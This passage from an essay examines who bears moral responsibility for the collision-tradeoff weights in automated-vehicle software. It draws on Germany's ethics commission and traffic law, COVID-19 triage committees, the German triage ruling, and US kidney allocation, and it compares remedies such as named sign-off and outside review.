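The ninth rule is harder to apply, because Anna could cite it for either ratio. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". It also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk to sacrifice people who don't. In the worked example, path A has the lower expected toll, so the allowance for reducing injuries favours it. Path B spares a pedestrian who has no part in the car's journey, so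 the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people seems to favour that path.

The commission's reasoning helps a little. It thought that programming a car to minimise casualties could be acceptable if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, and compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the five people in the example has a 0.020 risk of death under path A and 0.024 under path B, so path A is in their interest. But someone who always walks faces a risk of 0.10 under path A and none under path B. The argument therefore works only for people who regularly switch roles, which excludes a child who never rides in such a car.

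A commission member gave a related defence in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save more people on the ground. The member saw an important difference, because we can identify the people on the airliner, while a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. Anna doesn't know the victims' names, but she does know that under her ratio they will all be pedestrians.

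The commission reached no full consensus on the hardest question, which was what a car should do when several people are already in danger. Choosing the course that kills the fewest seemed reasonable, but the members recommended further study. They also held that nobody can program a real choice between two lives in a way that is "ethically unquestionable", and worried that a programmer's decision, even a correct one, remains an "external decision" imposed on the people in the car. An engineer who hoped the commission would settle the question would find that its members shared her doubts.

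In 2021 parliament added provisions on driverless vehicles to the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm, give human life the highest priority, and, where it can't avoid endangering one life or another, apply no further weighting by personal characteristics. The clause doesn't mention how many people are at risk, how likely they are to die or whether they are inside the car, so both 0.25 and 0.30 appear to comply with it.

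The act is more specific about who is responsible for the car. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements, and the federal motor transport authority then grants a permit. A human supervisor must be able to switch the driving system off, and the authority may ask for that person's name and qualifications. After an accident or a near miss, the vehicle's keeper must store data, including the software version. An investigator could therefore find out which ratio the car was using and who was supervising it, but these provisions don't require anyone to record who picked the ratio.

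The commission compared collision software to an airbag. A death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly "remains a wrong", but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect. Williams held a similar view of the lorry driver. Under such a rule, Anna would not be blamed, but the death would still count as something bad. An honest rule probably can't give her more relief than that.

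### Triage teams

Hospitals have more experience than carmakers in moving such decisions away from the person closest to the victim. When hospitals were at risk of running out of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, many American triage plans assigned the decision to a triage officer or committee instead of the doctor at the bedside. Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley explained the reasons in *The Toughest Triage* (2020). Bedside doctors could keep advocating for their own patients and could appeal decisions. The committee could consider all patients' needs together, and its members would share a burden that might otherwise fall on one exhausted doctor.

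In *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak*, one doctor who had no such buffer described feeling "like a judge who should play God" and becoming "like a robot to survive". Criteria did not necessarily help, because they kept changing as knowledge of the disease grew and colleagues interpreted them differently. The inconsistency left some doctors with a deep sense of injustice.

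*Experience of moral distress among doctors at emergency departments in Stockholm* found that several doctors were distressed at having to follow stricter triage criteria, and one described sending people home "without a real clinical judgement". Others thought clear guidelines made decisions easier and protected them from distress. This is most likely because people find a rule comforting when they agree with it and distressing when they think it makes them treat someone badly.

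The committee members were troubled too. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* observed real Dutch triage teams as they ranked cases written by their peers, at a time when the country might have needed them to triage actual patients. It concluded that the task may distress team members, classed decisions to withhold life-saving treatment as potentially morally injurious events, and advised hospitals to offer psychological support. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, which studied a similar exercise in Washington State, found that the work could feel "antithetical to participants' professional values". The teams were supposed to think about the whole population but were reluctant to stop thinking about individual patients.

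Separation therefore seems to move some of the burden rather than remove it. How much it moves is unknown, because the interviews covered doctors who had treated real patients, while the simulations covered teams whose decisions affected no real patients. A fair test would compare bedside doctors in hospitals with and without triage committees, and would also follow the committee members.

Anna is further from the patient than either group because she writes criteria for people who are still well, whereas a triage officer applies criteria to people who are ill that day. If an outside body set her ratio, she would become more like the triage officer, and these studies give no reason to expect that she would feel nothing.

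### A rule that doctors fought

Germany tried to regulate triage by statute, and some doctors said the statute violated their consciences. In 2021 the constitutional court ordered parliament to protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. The resulting law of December 2022 applied to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty as such. They could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree.

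Fourteen emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the triage law in the constitutional court, supported by their union, the Marburger Bund. According to the medical news report *Ärzteverband reicht Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Triage-Regel ein*, the union said the rule forced doctors to make decisions that contradicted their idea of their profession and caused them severe conflicts of conscience. In an earlier comment on the draft, the union had objected especially to the ban on reassigning treatment. It argued that a patient with little hope might keep a ventilator while someone with a good chance of survival died without one, and that the ban would only shift the dilemma from the intensive care ward to the emergency department.

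The court declared the law void in an order published on 4 November 2025. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) explains that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because regulating triage is up to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court accepted that treatment decisions can in principle affect a doctor's freedom of conscience, but it rejected that part of the complaint because the doctors had described their work in general instead of specific decisions about individual patients. It did not rule on whether the criteria themselves were acceptable.

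That reasoning could be a problem for engineers. Anna specifies everything in advance, so she never makes a decision about an individual. If courts applied the same test to an engineer who refused to set a tradeoff weight, she might have no specific decision to show them until someone had died. This is only an inference, since the doctors were challenging a statute and an engineer would more likely be in dispute with an employer.

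Reactions to the ruling reflected different views of what a rule does for the person who applies it. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed the decision, arguing that no law can ever regulate triage because it always requires judgment in the individual case. In the SPD's *Dr. Christos Pantazis zum heutigen Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the Social Democratic politician Christos Pantazis wanted a new framework to give doctors legal certainty and so relieve them in extreme situations. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), a statement from the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the national disability council, said that disabled people again feared discrimination in a crisis and that their protection might now depend on where they lived.

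The disability council has the better argument about the law's purpose. Parliament wrote it to protect patients from doctors' judgment, so some discomfort among doctors was predictable and doesn't prove that the law was wrong. The ban on reassigning treatment is different, because doctors could reasonably believe that it would lead to more deaths. Anna could face the same problem. If a law required her to protect pedestrians first, she would no longer be the one choosing path B, but she would still have to program it, and by her own calculation 20 more people would die per 1,000 encounters.

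### Weights chosen in public

The allocation of kidneys for transplant in the United States is a more hopeful example. According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out a new allocation formula between 2004 and 2014. The usual way of building such systems leaves technical experts "holding the moral microphone", according to a description of the book on The Living Library, a website about governance.

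An early proposal relied heavily on how many extra years of life a transplant would give each patient. It would have saved more years in total, but many people objected because it would also have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. The compromise that took effect on 4 December 2014 gives the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adult candidates with the longest predicted survival after a transplant. Predicted survival matters much less for the rest. Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a talk by Robinson, notes that the process addressed hard ethical questions explicitly and used simulation and auditing.

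Simulation lets people see the consequences of a weight before they argue about it. A data scientist can say what each option would do and leave the choice to others. This gives the choice legitimacy and reduces the data scientist's discretion, and anyone can read the debate. Nobody seems to have asked the data scientists whether it also eased their moral burden.

The transplant network has since asked people for weights more directly. In early 2022, 431 participants compared priorities for kidney allocation two at a time, such as waiting time against the efficient placement of organs (OPTN, 2022). A method called the analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into weights. If someone judges one of two priorities to be three times as important as the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The participants only advised the network's kidney committee, which used the results to decide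 which scenarios to simulate.

The same method could set Anna's ratio, but it would leave her some discretion. Her car changes path when total risk counts 3.5 times as much as the worst individual risk. It would take path A if the public answered "four times" and path B if the public answered "three times". If half gave each answer, the ordinary average would be 3.5, an exact tie. The geometric mean, which analysts often use with this method, would be about 3.46, so the car would take path B. Someone, probably an engineer, still has to choose which average to use.

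Public consultation has other limits. The kidney formula took more than a decade, but car software changes every few months. The 431 participants came from the transplant community and had a strong reason to take part. Almost everyone is a pedestrian, but few people other than carmakers' staff would join a consultation on planner weights. A supplier's update can also change the car's path, so a public body would have to approve the car's behaviour in test scenarios as well as the weights.

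### Comparing the remedies

Without waiting for a law or a consultation, a company could make one named person sign for the tradeoff weights, require several people to approve them, submit them to an outside reviewer, or let engineers decline the task on grounds of conscience. No published study seems to have tested any of these measures on engineers who set such weights, so the table rests on inference.

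| Remedy | Engineer's distress | Whether someone stays answerable | Quality of the decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sign-off | Probably higher for the signatory, lower for everyone else | Yes, clearly | Probably better | Laboratory experiments |
| Unanimous approval | Possibly lower, because people share it | Only if each person has a separate part to check | Stops more harmful changes, but invites careless approval | Mostly arithmetic |
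| Outside review | Lower if the reviewer can settle the question | Yes, if the reviewer publishes its reasons | Better if the reviewer has its own information | Case histories |
| Right to object | Lower for the objector, possibly higher for a replacement | Not by itself | Could be worse if critics step aside | Interviews |

Named sign-off has the best experimental support, though the evidence is still thin. In the experiments with fake shocks and live mice, people did less harm when they decided alone. But a signatory has nobody to share the blame with after a crash, so the role should go to someone senior enough to delay the launch and paid partly to take that responsibility, not to a recent graduate.

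The weakness of unanimous approval is that no single approval seems decisive. The German triage law sensibly addressed this by requiring the two doctors to examine patients independently. The equivalent at a car company would be for two engineers to run their own simulations before seeing each other's results.

Under the commission's twelfth rule, an independent body should review the guidance for programming automated vehicles, and the public should be able to see it. Engineers have more time for such review than doctors do. *Moral distress and positive experiences of ICU staff during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that intensive care staff had little time for ethics consultations when they most needed them, whereas Anna had months. But a reviewer who only raises questions could leave her worse off. The city team that used an ethics toolkit learned to see problems but had nobody who would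 settle them.

A right to object protects the engineer's conscience more than it protects the public. In many countries doctors may decline to perform abortions, usually on condition that the patient can find someone else. A similar rule for engineers would pass the tradeoff to a colleague with fewer doubts. The company could learn from the refusal, and so reduce the loss to the public, by requiring a written answer to the objection before anyone else takes over the task.

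These remedies work better together. A public body could set a permitted range for the ratio, a named executive could sign for the value chosen within that range, and an outside reviewer could rerun the simulations. Anna could object in writing at any stage. She would still have enough discretion to notice a mistake, but she would no longer be the only person who had thought about the number.

### Whether guilt is a useful warning

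Relieving engineers at all might be a mistake, because an engineer who dreads killing someone may run one more simulation. Dennis Gioia's worry had faded by the time he voted against recalling the Pinto. If a rule made Anna worry less, pedestrians would lose one of their protections.

The objection is strongest before launch, when worry can still change the design, and against rules that hide who made the choice. "The regulator approved the ratio" would hide this just as "management approved the ratio" does, and it would sound more respectable. The objection is much weaker after a crash that followed from a defensible choice, when feeling guilty would not help Anna correct anything.

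Guilt is also an unreliable way to detect faults. An engineer may not feel guilty until they see footage of a crash, although a fault that nobody has filmed can kill just as many people. People who feel guilty easily will raise false alarms, while others will miss real faults.

A company or a regulator could get the warning in another way. The commission wanted a public agency to collect the lessons of accidents involving automated vehicles, and German law already requires vehicle keepers to store data on near misses. If those records went back to the people who set the weights, Anna would learn that the car kept passing too close to pedestrians, whether or not she was prone to lying awake worrying.
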